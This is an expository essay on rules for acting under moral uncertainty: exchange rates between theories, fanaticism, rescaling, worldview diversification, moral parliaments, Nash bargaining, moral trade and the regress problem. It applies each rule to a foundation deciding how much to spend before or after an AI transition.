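Finding a case on which two theories agree is an obvious way to set an exchange rate between them, but it can fail. MacAskill and colleagues show how with the example of a drug that gives a patient nine more years of life. A utilitarian values the extra years at 9, however long the patient has already lived. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off might value a life at the square root of its length.

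| Years already lived | Utilitarian value of nine more | Value with priority to the worse-off | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 64 | 9 | √73 − √64 = 0.54 | about 17 to 1 |

On both theories, saving two patients of the same age is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate between the theories depends on which patients one uses to set it.

The case used to put two moral theories on a common scale can determine which theory guides a donor thinking about future generations. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If the two are scaled to assign the same value to an improvement in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every decision in a world of billions, because one person's gain barely changes the average there. If they are scaled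 to match in a world with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism will determine almost every decision instead.

MacAskill and colleagues think some comparisons are still meaningful. They discuss someone who gives her family's welfare more weight than strangers' and then comes to suspect that everyone counts equally. She should probably raise strangers to her family's level if she was moved by how arbitrary it is who her relatives are, or lower her family to strangers' level if she was attracted by a simpler theory. A donor who moves from a present-focused view to one that includes future people could reason the same way. She might keep the value of a year of life for a child alive today fixed, and give a year of a future person's life the same value.

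Gustafsson doubts that this removes the arbitrariness. Even if all moral theories used one universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism could rank everything identically, with every difference twice as large in one as in the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favor either version, so how a person divides her credence between them would be as arbitrary as an exchange rate. He still concludes that averaging may be the best rule available. Someone who picks an arbitrary exchange rate and keeps to it will never follow a plan that is worse according to every theory she finds credible.

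Keeping to a rate makes the donor consistent but gives her no basis for choosing the rate, which in the example matters more than anything else she has to estimate.

| Weight of one flourishing-focused unit | Best x |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 |
| 1 | 53 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10 |

### Fanaticism

With a weight of 1,000, the donor does almost exactly what the flourishing-focused view would recommend on its own, even though the other two views have a combined credence of 60%. Lowering her credence in the flourishing-focused view doesn't reduce its influence much. If her credence in it were only 1%, with the rest split evenly between the other two, then with equal units she should spend about 86 units early, but with the weight of 1,000 she should spend about 14.

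Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with enormous stakes can determine what a person does even though she gives it only a tiny credence. This is a practical worry for anyone dividing money between periods. If a donor scales her moral views to agree on the value of a year of life today, as above, and thinks the money she saves for later could affect trillions of future people, a factor of 1,000 is modest.

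The problem gets worse if the stakes are infinite. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but has a 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If that theory makes lying infinitely wrong, then the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and under the rule Doug must let the ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule can't rank the options.

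Doug could avoid this by giving such theories zero credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held them. They suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, with no measure of how much worse one is than another. Their main reply is that the same difficulty arises for purely empirical uncertainty, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. That is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help a donor who has to decide this year or make the answer of 14 easier to accept.

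In finite cases, she can at least ask where the factor of 1,000 comes from. If it reflects how many people her money could affect, she has reason to take the flourishing-focused view very seriously, and she should check whether she can in fact affect them. If it comes only from the choice of unit, it gives her no reason to hold more money.

### Giving each view an equal say

A donor who thinks there is no true exchange rate can rescale the views so that none dominates because of its units. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. In the example, the worst value on each view is 10, which comes from putting everything in the period that view considers less valuable. The gaps are therefore 21.6, 12.4 and 21.6, and dividing each view's numbers by its gap gives

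Merged a = 0.3 × 3/21.6 + 0.3 × 2/12.4 + 0.4 × 1/21.6 ≈ 0.109

Merged b = 0.3 × 1/21.6 + 0.3 × 1/12.4 + 0.4 × 3/21.6 ≈ 0.094

x ≈ 57

The survival-focused view had the smallest gap, so rescaling increases its influence. That view favours early spending, so the result is higher than 53. Multiplying the flourishing-focused view's numbers by 1,000 no longer changes the result, because that view's gap grows by the same factor.

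MacAskill and colleagues object that the gap depends only on the most extreme options. They imagine a woman with a 1% credence that lying is always forbidden and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If she rescales over everything she could conceivably do, one lie becomes as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. She then shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

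They would instead equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. They argue that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, and that the square root of the variance measures how far a theory is from such indifference. If the donor weights every split between 0 and 100 equally when calculating the variance, x ≈ 58, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters in this example.

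But she did have to choose those weights. Without weights, listing the same option twice under different names would change the variance, which could change the decision. MacAskill and colleagues therefore assign each option a size, and if someone divides an option, its parts share that size. Gustafsson objects that they don't justify any particular assignment.

Rescaling also makes the answer depend on options the donor will never choose. Suppose she plans to spend 57 units early, and a new rule caps early spending at 80. The rule shouldn't affect her, but it removes the worst option on the flourishing-focused view, which was to spend all 100 early. The gap between the best and worst options on that view shrinks from 21.6 to 9.3. Rescaling then more than doubles the view's influence, and the best x falls from 57 to 39. Under plain averaging, the best x would stay at 53.

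MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of result. Calculating the variance over all conceivable options would avoid it, but hardly anyone could do that calculation. Such results seem a serious problem for a foundation, because its staff decide which options to put before the board and could change the decision by adding one that nobody would ever take.

Gustafsson's objection also applies to rescaling. When there are only two options, both methods make the difference in value between the options equally large on every theory, so the option that is better on the more credible theory always ranks first. Someone who rescales will therefore choose the risky option after reading either argument, as will someone who follows her favourite theory.

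### When the merged ranking divides the money

Each of these rules has split the money between the two periods because of diminishing returns, although none includes a principle in favour of diversification. Even a donor who was certain of the present-focused view would hold 10 units, because the first few units held do more good than the last few spent early. So a foundation that funds both kinds of work isn't necessarily hedging between moral views.

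If returns are constant, each view instead values the split at ax + b(100 − x), and the results are very different.

| Rule | Best x with diminishing returns | Best x with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible view | 10 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 53 | 100 |
| Rescale to a common range | 57 | 100 |
| Rescale to a common variance | 58 | 100 |

Under plain averaging, spending everything early is worth 190 and holding everything is worth 180, so all the money is spent early because of a very small advantage. If the donor's credence in the flourishing-focused view rose from 40% to 43%, with the other two views losing credence equally, she would have to hold all 100 units. With diminishing returns, the same change would only lower x from 53 to 50.

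Between these cases, the result depends on how quickly returns diminish. The square root is a power of 0.5. With a power of 0.9, plain averaging gives x ≈ 63, and with 0.99 it gives more than 99. Cook and Corlouer used a power of 0.3 for spending on safety research, which would give about 52. If they were roughly right, a large funder who averages her views and has the right exchange rate should divide her money fairly evenly, even if she is unsure of her exact credences.

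A small donor faces nearly constant returns whatever the shape of the curve, so her choice should depend on how other donors divide their money. Suppose other donors have 100 units in total, spend 70 early and hold 30, and she accepts the merged figures of 1.9 and 1.8. One more unit spent early then adds 1.9 / (2√70), or about 0.11, and one more unit held adds 1.8 / (2√30), or about 0.16. She should therefore hold everything she has, although if she controlled the whole budget, she should spend slightly more than half of it early, given the same figures.

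## Rules that divide resources between worldviews

A donor who can't find a common scale for comparing her worldviews can keep them separate. She can divide her money or votes among them, usually in proportion to how credible she finds each one, and use each share according to that worldview.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving has worked roughly this way for a decade. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined worldview diversification as putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind every worldview a funder finds highly plausible (*Worldview Diversification*, 2016).

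He starts with the case against it. Bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100. A dollar spent on campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens. If each hen's life is then 25% better for two years, that is worth 100 hen-years per dollar, or 10,000 for $100. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the nets. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much should still think them 100 times as good, and someone who thinks hens don't matter should think them worthless. The two causes are about equal only if a hen's year is worth close to one ten-thousandth of a human's, which would be a coincidence. So giving based on one worldview probably does far more good than giving based on the others. Even a 1% chance that a worldview is true seems to justify giving it everything if the money would then do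 10,000 times as much good. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but that reason doesn't apply to a foundation, which doesn't go bankrupt if its grants do no good.

Karnofsky's first reason for diversifying anyway is diminishing returns. He guesses that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good in causes such as AI risk. Cook and Corlouer's power of 0.3 implies almost exactly the same ratio. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others.

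Everything on the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10

A tenth on each: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14

Concentrating is the better of these two plans only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. If returns diminish in the same way at every scale, the best plan gives the top worldview slightly over half the money and does nearly 16 units of good, so the argument doesn't support equal shares either. The argument also adds up good across worldviews, so it requires the common unit that the donor couldn't find.

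His second reason doesn't. In his thought experiment, people with different values have to agree how to use resources before any of them knows how much each will have. Karnofsky thinks they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. He guesses that the rich person would then achieve half as much by her own standards as she could have, while the others would gain far more. A donor torn between worldviews can treat each worldview as one of those people. He also suggests that she put more into neglected areas, so her split would depend partly on what other donors fund.

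The remaining reasons to diversify are practical. A funder with staff and grantees in several causes can expand quickly in any of them if its beliefs change, and it can advise donors who have reached different conclusions. It is also easier for outsiders to understand, and it gets more feedback on its judgement. If it backs ten long shots that each have a 10% chance of a large success (an invented figure), it has a 65% chance of at least one, whereas a funder that backs a single long shot may never find out whether it chooses well. But these benefits take years, and staff hired now may have much less time to prove useful before the transition than the ten years that staff hired in 2016 have had. Karnofsky wouldn't recommend diversification to someone who gives $100 a year, or even $100,000, or to anyone highly confident in one cause.

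Coefficient Giving now names four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and the interests of animals as well as humans. It generally sets their shares by how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula, and accepts that the division won't be the best possible by any single standard. None of the four concerns a particular period, so the shares don't determine how much to hold for later. In 2017 the funder planned to replace its single benchmark for giving now versus later with a separate one for each pot of money, which would require working out the timing for each pot separately.

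### What fixed shares cost

The researcher Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to the simplest version, in which each cause gets the same amount every year. His objection is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here:

| | Last million spent on health | Last million spent on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 units of health | 4 units of safety |
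| Year 2 | 4 units of health | 10 units of safety |

If the funder moves a million from safety to health in the first year and moves it back in the second, health gains 10 units and then loses 4, while safety loses 4 and then gains 10, so both end up 6 units ahead. Economists call a change that benefits some and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. By keeping the shares fixed, the funder acts as if a unit of safety were worth 2.5 units of health in one year and 0.4 in the next. Within months, a transition could change what each cause can achieve, and fixed yearly shares would then be especially wasteful.

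Sempere would rather have funders estimate how much progress in each cause is worth and equalise marginal value across causes and years. He admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He also considers letting worldviews trade, but dislikes the resulting exchange rates because they would depend on accidents such as who negotiates better.

One reply on the forum copy of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* is that fixed yearly budgets cause the problem, since a funder with only one worldview would have it too. In the example, the funder could spend a million of the second-year health budget in the first year and save a million of the first-year safety budget for the second. Each worldview would gain the same 6 units, and the funder wouldn't have to value one worldview's work by the other's standards. Another reply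 is that charities need steady income, and it would be hard to keep animal welfare organisations running if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. A funder could meet this objection by rebalancing only every few years, but a short intelligence explosion might be over before the next review.

The discussion also includes a thought experiment in which every animal but one koala has died. A funder with a fixed share for animals would spend all of it on the koala. A commenter answered that shares should belong to moral views, not to causes. A moral view that gives weight to animals also gives weight to people, so most of its share would go to helping people. Fixed budgets for the periods before and during the transition would likewise be shares for causes. A share for a present-focused view could still fund work during the transition if that helped people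 alive today.

### Each view with its own share

The philosopher Harry Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. It seems natural for her to give 60% to the first cause and 40% to the second, but the usual rules for handling moral uncertainty rarely produce this split. Lloyd proposes assigning each theory a share of her resources equal to her credence in it and, if there is no agreement between theories, using each share as its own theory recommends.

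This can mean two things for the donor with 100 units from the previous section. Imagine that she appoints a manager for each view. The present-focused and survival-focused managers get 30 units each and the flourishing-focused manager gets 40. They would ideally have the whole foundation spend 90, 80 and 10 units early. If each manager divides her own share in her ideal proportion, early spending is

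x = 0.9 × 30 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 27 + 24 + 4 = 55

But none of the managers should be satisfied with this, because each cares about the total spent in each period, regardless of who spends it. The flourishing-focused manager wanted only 10 units of early spending, and her colleagues are already providing 51, so she does better to hold all 40 of hers. The other two can see that the total will then fall short of what they want, so they spend their last few units early too.

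x = 30 + 30 + 0 = 60

At 60, no manager can do better by changing her own split. When total early spending is between 10 and 80, one manager wants less of it and two want more. Each therefore puts everything into one period, even though all three think the ideal budget includes some of both. Managers who can see each other's plans will stay at x = 55 only if they have agreed not to react.

Reacting does little harm here, because both kinds of spending do some good on every view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example where it wastes all the money. A donor is torn between a theory on which more births make the world better and one on which they make it worse. If she spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, the two cancel out, although malaria nets would have been better than nothing on both theories.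 Something similar could happen if a present-focused manager paid to speed up AI, so that its medicines came sooner, while a survival-focused manager paid to slow it down. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the imagined representatives should bargain with each other before spending anything.

### A parliament of views

Shares also don't help with a choice that can't be divided, such as whether to lock the whole endowment away until 2035. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person could settle such questions by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out how the parliament might vote.

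With 100 delegates, a majority vote on early spending settles on x = 80, the survival-focused ideal. The 60 present-focused and survival-focused delegates prefer it to anything lower, and the 70 survival-focused and flourishing-focused delegates prefer it to anything higher. By flourishing-focused standards, it achieves only 71% of the best possible value, even though that view has 40 seats. If each delegate instead casts one vote for their ideal and the option with the most votes wins, the result is x = 10, the same as following the most credible view.

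Newberry and Ord want to protect minorities and keep the largest party from winning outright. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, but the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes. The delegates therefore expect that failing to reach a deal would mean a 30% chance of x = 90, a 30% chance of x = 80 and a 40% chance of x = 10. Because returns diminish, any fixed x from about 39 to 69 is better than this gamble on all three views. A majority could impose 80, but it has a reason to make concessions as long as it believes the other 40 votes give x = 10 a 40% chance.

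The method depends on the delegates never finding out how the parliament really decides. Newberry and Ord can stipulate this because the delegates are imaginary. A foundation with a real programme officer for each view couldn't keep the real rule secret for long, so it would have to either hold actual lotteries or let the largest group win.

Voting can also go round in circles. This can't happen with a single number like x if each view has one ideal and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. But suppose the donor gives equal credence to three views and chooses between spending everything before, during or after the transition:

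| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | Before | During | After |
| View 2 | During | After | Before |
| View 3 | After | Before | During |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer effort before the transition to effort during it, two thirds prefer effort during it to effort after it, and two thirds prefer effort after it to effort before it. A board that compared two options at each meeting could keep changing its plan forever. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect. The problem is smaller if the parliament settles many decisions together, but a single vote on everything a donor will ever do is too complicated to be much use.

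### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a standard formula from economics for what bargainers would agree on. It is named after the mathematician John Nash. The donor takes each view's gain over the outcome if there is no deal, raises it to the power of her credence in that view, and multiplies the results. For the three managers, she picks the x that maximises

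(present-focused gain)^0.3 × (survival-focused gain)^0.3 × (flourishing-focused gain)^0.4

Multiplying all of one view's figures by 1,000 multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the best x stays the same and she needs no exchange rate between the views. Splitting one view into two identical ones doesn't change the best x either, though a similar split did change the result of following the most credible view.

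She does need to know what happens if there is no deal, and for imaginary bargainers there is no fact about this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention three possibilities. The first is a lottery in which each view gets its way with a probability equal to its credence. The second assigns each view the value of its worst available option, even if no single option is that bad on all of them. The third is doing nothing. If doing nothing means that the money does no good on any view, the baseline is zero for all of them and x ≈ 54. The lottery and the worst values both give x ≈ 55.

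That agreement is a little misleading, because money in a foundation usually stays invested until somebody approves a grant. A more realistic assumption is that the foundation holds all 100 units if the managers don't reach a deal. Holding everything is already worth 30 by flourishing-focused standards, out of a possible 31.6, so the flourishing-focused manager can accept only a deal with x below 36, and the formula gives x ≈ 18. If the donor has promised to spend everything early unless the managers agree otherwise, the formula gives x ≈ 82.

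| Rule | Best x with diminishing returns | Best x with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager splits her share in her ideal proportion | 55 | 60 |
| Each manager reacts to the others | 60 | 60 |
| Majority vote | 80 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means the money does no good | 54 | 62 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means a lottery over the ideals | 55 | 60 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means holding everything | 18 | 0 |
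| Nash bargaining, no deal means spending everything early | 82 | 100 |

So under Nash bargaining, whoever writes the foundation's default policy may influence the timing more than all of the donor's credences do. Lloyd's shares suggest a less arbitrary default, in which each manager spends her own share if talks fail. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) likewise starts the bargainers with resources in proportion to credence. But if the managers react to each other, that default is x = 60, and any other x is worse on at least one view, so bargaining would leave x unchanged.

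With constant returns, most of these rules still divide the money, whereas averaging puts it all into one period. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that many people want to split their giving in such cases. They doubt that Nash bargaining captures the reason, because with constant returns it ranks a lottery with a 60% chance of spending everything early and a 40% chance of holding everything as highly as a certain 60/40 split. People who want to split the money would probably be less happy to let a weighted coin decide where all of it goes.

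Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry that the result of bargaining depends on what counts as one decision. In one example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. The first choice matters much more under common-sense morality, and the second much more under utilitarianism. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each view on the choice where it has more at stake, so she doesn't kill and she gives the money to preventing extinction. If she bargains over them one at a time, she tosses a coin for each. A foundation that bargains over every grant separately would likewise miss deals that it could find by planning its whole budget at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of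 averaging is better than bargaining.

Lloyd objects instead that Nash bargaining gives proportional shares only in special cases. Suppose the value of the banker's health spending rises with its square root, while the value of her other spending rises linearly. If failing to agree would give each theory its worst outcome, global health gets 43% of the money, despite her 60% credence in the theory that favours it.

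### Trading money across the transition

The 100-unit example leaves no room for trade because it has only one kind of spending in each period. In reality, people also disagree about what to buy. A present-focused manager might fund medicine before the transition and find little worth funding after it, while a flourishing-focused manager might think the best uses of money come later.

Suppose part of the foundation's wealth is in AI shares that it can't sell until after the transition, and each manager has a claim on some of them. A claim on 10 units of money after the transition may be worth 1 unit of present money to the present-focused manager and 5 to the flourishing-focused manager. If the first sells it to the second at any price between 1 and 5, both are better off. At a price of 3, each gains what she considers the equivalent of 2 units. Ord (2015) called this kind of exchange between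 people with different moral views "moral trade". Each manager only has to compare money now with money later by her own standards, without persuading the other or comparing moral theories.

Sempere's complaint still applies, since neither view determines whether the exchange rate should be 1.5 or 4.5. But he also wants funders to take every Pareto improvement, and a trade at an arbitrary rate is better for both sides than no trade.

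Managers who disagree about when the transition will come can also trade. Suppose the survival-focused manager thinks there is an 80% chance that it comes before 2032, while the present-focused manager thinks the chance is 20%. The survival-focused manager takes some money now and promises to repay 10 units in 2032 if the transition hasn't come. Ignoring interest, she expects the promise to cost her 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, while her colleague expects it to be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both therefore expect to gain if she receives between 2 and 8 units now. Rethink Priorities describes a similar deal, a loan from the global health worldview's budget to deal with an urgent catastrophic risk.

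This second trade is a bet about facts, and only one side can win it. If the donor gives the two forecasts equal weight, she values the promise at 5, so at that price she expects neither side to gain money on average. She may still like the loan, because it provides more money for urgent work before a deadline that may be close. But a manager who wins will also have more money for the rest of her programme, and being right about a date doesn't make her moral view more credible. The foundation may do better to adopt one forecast, with all its uncertainty, and let the managers trade only on differences in their values.

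### Who enforces the bargain

A debt between worldviews inside one foundation is an entry in a spreadsheet, and the board that approved it can cancel it. The risk that a debt is never repaid may be greatest when a worldview becomes more alarming every year. In the forum discussion of Sempere's post, a commenter imagines an AI risk budget that keeps borrowing from the farm animal budget, with repayment promised once AI risk seems less alarming. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other worldviews in case the alarming one is badly wrong, so the foundation can't assume that the alarm will pass. The commenter suggests stating in advance what would raise or lower it. A cap on total borrowing would be cruder but easier to enforce.

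Changes in the donor's beliefs raise another problem. Suppose the present-focused and survival-focused managers have spent their 60 units, and the donor's credence in the flourishing-focused view then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. She could take 20 of the 40 units still held and give them to the other two managers. If her credence in the present-focused view had fallen instead, she could have taken nothing back. Because the donor can reclaim only unspent money, the flourishing-focused manager has a reason to spend sooner than her own view recommends. Moving that manager's share into an independent foundation would remove this pressure, but the donor could then no longer reclaim the money even if she had very good reasons to change her mind.

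A bargain that runs past the transition also depends on someone honouring it afterwards. If both managers think there is a 50% chance that anyone will honour the claim on 10 units, the claim is worth 0.5 units to the seller and 2.5 to the buyer, so they can still trade at a lower price. Trade can break down when they disagree about how reliable the seller is. If the seller is sure she will honour the claim, she won't accept less than 1 unit, and a buyer who thinks the chance is below 20% won't offer that much.

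The present-focused manager can mostly avoid this problem by handing over the AI shares instead of promising to pay later. The buyer then faces only the risks of holding shares through the transition. A loan to someone who expects the transition soon is harder to secure, because she wants to spend the money and can't also leave it as a deposit. She could pledge her share of the foundation's income after 2032, but the lender would have to trust whoever controls that income by then to keep to the agreement.

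## Uncertainty about the rule itself

A donor who has worked through these rules may be as unsure about them as she was about the worldviews. The table shows how much of the hypothetical 100-unit budget each rule would have her spend before the transition. The middle column uses her original credences of 0.3 in the present-focused view, 0.3 in the survival-focused view and 0.4 in the flourishing-focused view. The last column uses 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55 respectively. Both columns assume diminishing returns.

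| Rule | Original credences | Changed credences |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible view | 10 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 53 | 40 |
| Rescale to a common range | 57 | 44 |
| Rescale to a common variance | 58 | 45 |
| Each manager splits her share in her ideal proportion | 55 | 44 |
| Each manager reacts to the others | 60 | 45 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means the money does no good | 54 | 43 |
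| Nash bargaining, no deal means a lottery over the ideals | 55 | 43 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means holding everything | 18 | 15 |
| Nash bargaining, no deal means spending everything early | 82 | 79 |
| Majority vote | 80 | 10 |

With the original credences, seven of the eleven answers fall between 53 and 60. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because a donor who ignored her credences and took the plain average of the three ideals (90, 80 and 10) would also get 60. When returns diminish this steeply, many compromises between those ideals fall in roughly the same range.

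The seven answers diverge under constant returns. Plain averaging and rescaling go to 100, while neutral bargaining and dividing the money among the managers stay near 60. So averaging and dividing the money agree in the example because of its square roots. Averaging also agrees with rescaling only because the three views happen to have similar scales. The agreement between neutral bargaining and dividing the money is more informative because it holds under constant returns and any change of units, although both methods use her credences, as bargaining weights or as shares.

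The donor also doesn't need to choose among the seven rules. Moving from 53 to 60 lowers the result by less than 4% of the best possible value on the flourishing-focused view and raises it by less than 3% on the present-focused view. But she does need to decide whether to use a rule that gives 10 or 80.

### Rules that jump

When the credences change, the seven middle answers fall by 11 to 15 units, but the majority-vote answer falls from 80 to 10. That whole drop happens as credence in the flourishing-focused view passes 50%, so a rise from 49% to 51% shifts 70 units from early spending to holding under majority vote, but fewer than two under averaging. The answer from following the most credible view can also jump. If six percentage points of the original credence moved from the flourishing-focused view to the present-focused view, that answer would rise from 10 to 90, while the averaging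 answer would rise only from 53 to 59.

Nobody can measure her own credences to within two percentage points, and one persuasive book could shift them by more. A donor who spends 80 units and then changes her mind can't get 70 of them back, and a foundation can't easily hire and dismiss staff each time its trustees reconsider their ethics. If 70 units depend on two points of credence, people who want the money also have a strong reason to lobby whoever sets the credences.

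A smooth rule can still be wrong, as always spending half the budget early would show, since it never produces a jump. A jump can also matter less than it seems. At the point where majority vote switches, spending 80 and spending 10 are almost equally good when judged by plain averaging, and each is 7–8% worse than the best split. The larger problem with majority vote here is that its recommendations are extreme on both sides of the switch. If the donor has only two options, such as locking up the endowment until 2035 or leaving it open, any rule that sometimes picks one and sometimes the other has to jump somewhere, unless it uses a lottery.

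### The regress

The donor may be unsure how much these reasons for preferring some rules to others should count. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in following the most credible view, which gives an answer of 10, 0.3 in averaging, which gives 53, and 0.3 in majority vote, which gives 80. If she follows her most credible rule, she spends 10. If she averages the three answers, weighted by her credences, she spends about 44. If she applies majority vote to them, she spends 53. She then needs a rule for choosing between 10, 44 and 53, and she can be uncertain about that rule too.

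Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, explains why uncertainty about the rule itself is a serious problem. Suppose a rule applies to people only if they accept it, and anyone unsure of a rule needs a further rule to permit acting on it. A reasonable person is never completely certain at any level, since there is even less to go on in ethics than in physics, so she is never permitted to do anything. This is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

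Philosophers disagree about which rule to follow under moral uncertainty. In *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Andrew Sepielli starts from the fact that people do manage to act. He distinguishes the mild doubt people have about anything they wouldn't bet their lives on from the conscious doubt that leaves them without direction. His uncertainty about guitar strings is only mild, so he can simply play a chord, but on a banjo he has to try. He argues that people need a rule only for conscious doubts, and that these run out at some level of rules about rules.

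Sepielli finds this unsatisfying. A swig of coffee might remove a doctor's doubts about a child's medicine, but prescribing the medicine would be just as reckless. He concludes that thinking about further rules only postpones the leap, but that a later leap is better because it accounts for more of the rules one finds plausible. On this advice, the donor should compare the rules in the table, give some weight to each one she finds credible, and then act. She would probably end up somewhere in the middle, but she couldn't claim to have shown that her choice was right.

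Tarsney objects that under Sepielli's position, even a perfect reasoner cannot act fully rationally. That seems a serious objection to a theory of rationality, but much less serious for a board that has to decide by a deadline.

### Whether the levels converge

The answers may instead get closer together at each level. Suppose the donor gives equal credence to averaging and to a cautious rule that takes the point halfway between the average and the lowest answer. If she starts with answers of 40 and 60, these rules give 50 and 45. Applying them again gives 47.5 and 46.25, and further rounds converge on about 46.7, so she doesn't have to decide which rule is correct.

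The economist Philip Trammell has proved a general result of this kind about the values of options rather than spending figures. As Tarsney describes it, the result requires that the donor find only finitely many rules credible at each level, and that every rule give every option a numerical value. Each rule must also place an option's value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. Even then, without further strong assumptions, the proof guarantees convergence only at levels beyond all the finite ones.

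Following the most credible view violates the condition about compromise, which matters here. Suppose the donor with answers of 10, 53 and 80 keeps the same credences in the same three methods at every level.

| Level | Most credible | Weighted average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 44 | 53 |
| 3 | 10 | 33 | 44 |
| 4 | 10 | 27 | 33 |

The answers converge on 10, even though she has 60% credence in the other two methods. A rule that never compromises can determine the result because the other rules' answers keep moving toward its own. If she instead found two uncompromising rules credible, one that always takes the lowest answer and one that always takes the highest, their answers would never converge.

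Sepielli has suggested a weaker hope, that the set of options that might be permissible can shrink but not grow from one level to the next. Tarsney replies that someone who gives a little credence to every possible rule can never exclude any option. That person's set doesn't grow, but only because it already contains every option.

### One rule that doesn't depend on being believed

Tarsney would end the regress by dropping the assumption that rules apply only to people who accept them. He thinks one rule applies to everyone, the enkratic principle that people should do what they believe they have most reason to do. To extend it to uncertainty, he uses expected choiceworthiness as a working version, though he is inclined to favour a related principle that usually gives similar results. On this view, the donor should spend 53 units early even if she doubts that averaging is the right rule.

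It is strange to tell someone to follow a rule that she has good reason to think false. Tarsney defends this by arguing that rationality is about matching choices to beliefs about what matters, and that being rational matters only as a means to acting well. On this view, a donor's doubts about malaria nets or future people should affect her budget, but her doubts about averaging shouldn't. He admits that this doesn't help her with uncertainty about rationality itself.

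His answer also requires an exchange rate between the views. If she is unsure of the rate, he tentatively suggests treating each possible rate as a separate version of a moral theory and averaging over the versions. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that one flourishing-focused unit is worth one unit or ten units on the other views. If she keeps the scale of the other two views fixed, a flourishing-focused unit has an average weight of 5.5, and she should spend about 21 units early. If she keeps the flourishing-focused scale fixed, a unit on the other views is worth 1 or 0.1, with an average of 0.55, and she should spend about 39 units early. Her beliefs about the ratio are the same in both calculations, so to choose between 21 and 39 she has to know which theory's stakes she is uncertain about, and she can't work that out from the exchange rates alone.

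### Denying that moral uncertainty matters

Brian Weatherson avoids the problem by denying that people need any rule for moral uncertainty. On his view, as Tarsney presents it, people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, given their evidence about the facts, whatever they believe about morality. If the flourishing-focused view is true, the donor should spend 10 units early, and if the present-focused view is true, she should spend 90. Her credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 make no difference, so she doesn't need a rule for combining them, but she still doesn't know how much to spend.

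Weatherson's best argument is that everyone has to judge people by some standard those people may reject. Even someone who recommends averaging must say what a person who rejects averaging ought to do. He writes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist", and he would prefer a standard about what is actually valuable to one about a technical method for handling doubt.

Elizabeth Harman supports a similar position with the example of a father who refuses to teach his daughter to drive because he suspects that driving conflicts with women's proper role. It would be odd if his suspicion made the refusal right in any interesting sense. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that a moral claim's actual probability matters, not how confident someone is in it. The father's credence is high, but the claim has almost no chance of being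 true. Similarly, a credence of 0.4 that a donor picked up from her friends can't justify holding most of her money unless she also has good grounds for it.

Sepielli defines the right choice under uncertainty as a person's best try at doing what she has most reason to do. She doesn't know which theory is true, so telling her to follow the true one can't identify her best try. This seems a strong objection to Weatherson's view as practical advice. But Sepielli also says that an action can't be her best try unless she is sure it is, so neither 10 nor 53 can be the best try of a donor who hesitates between them.

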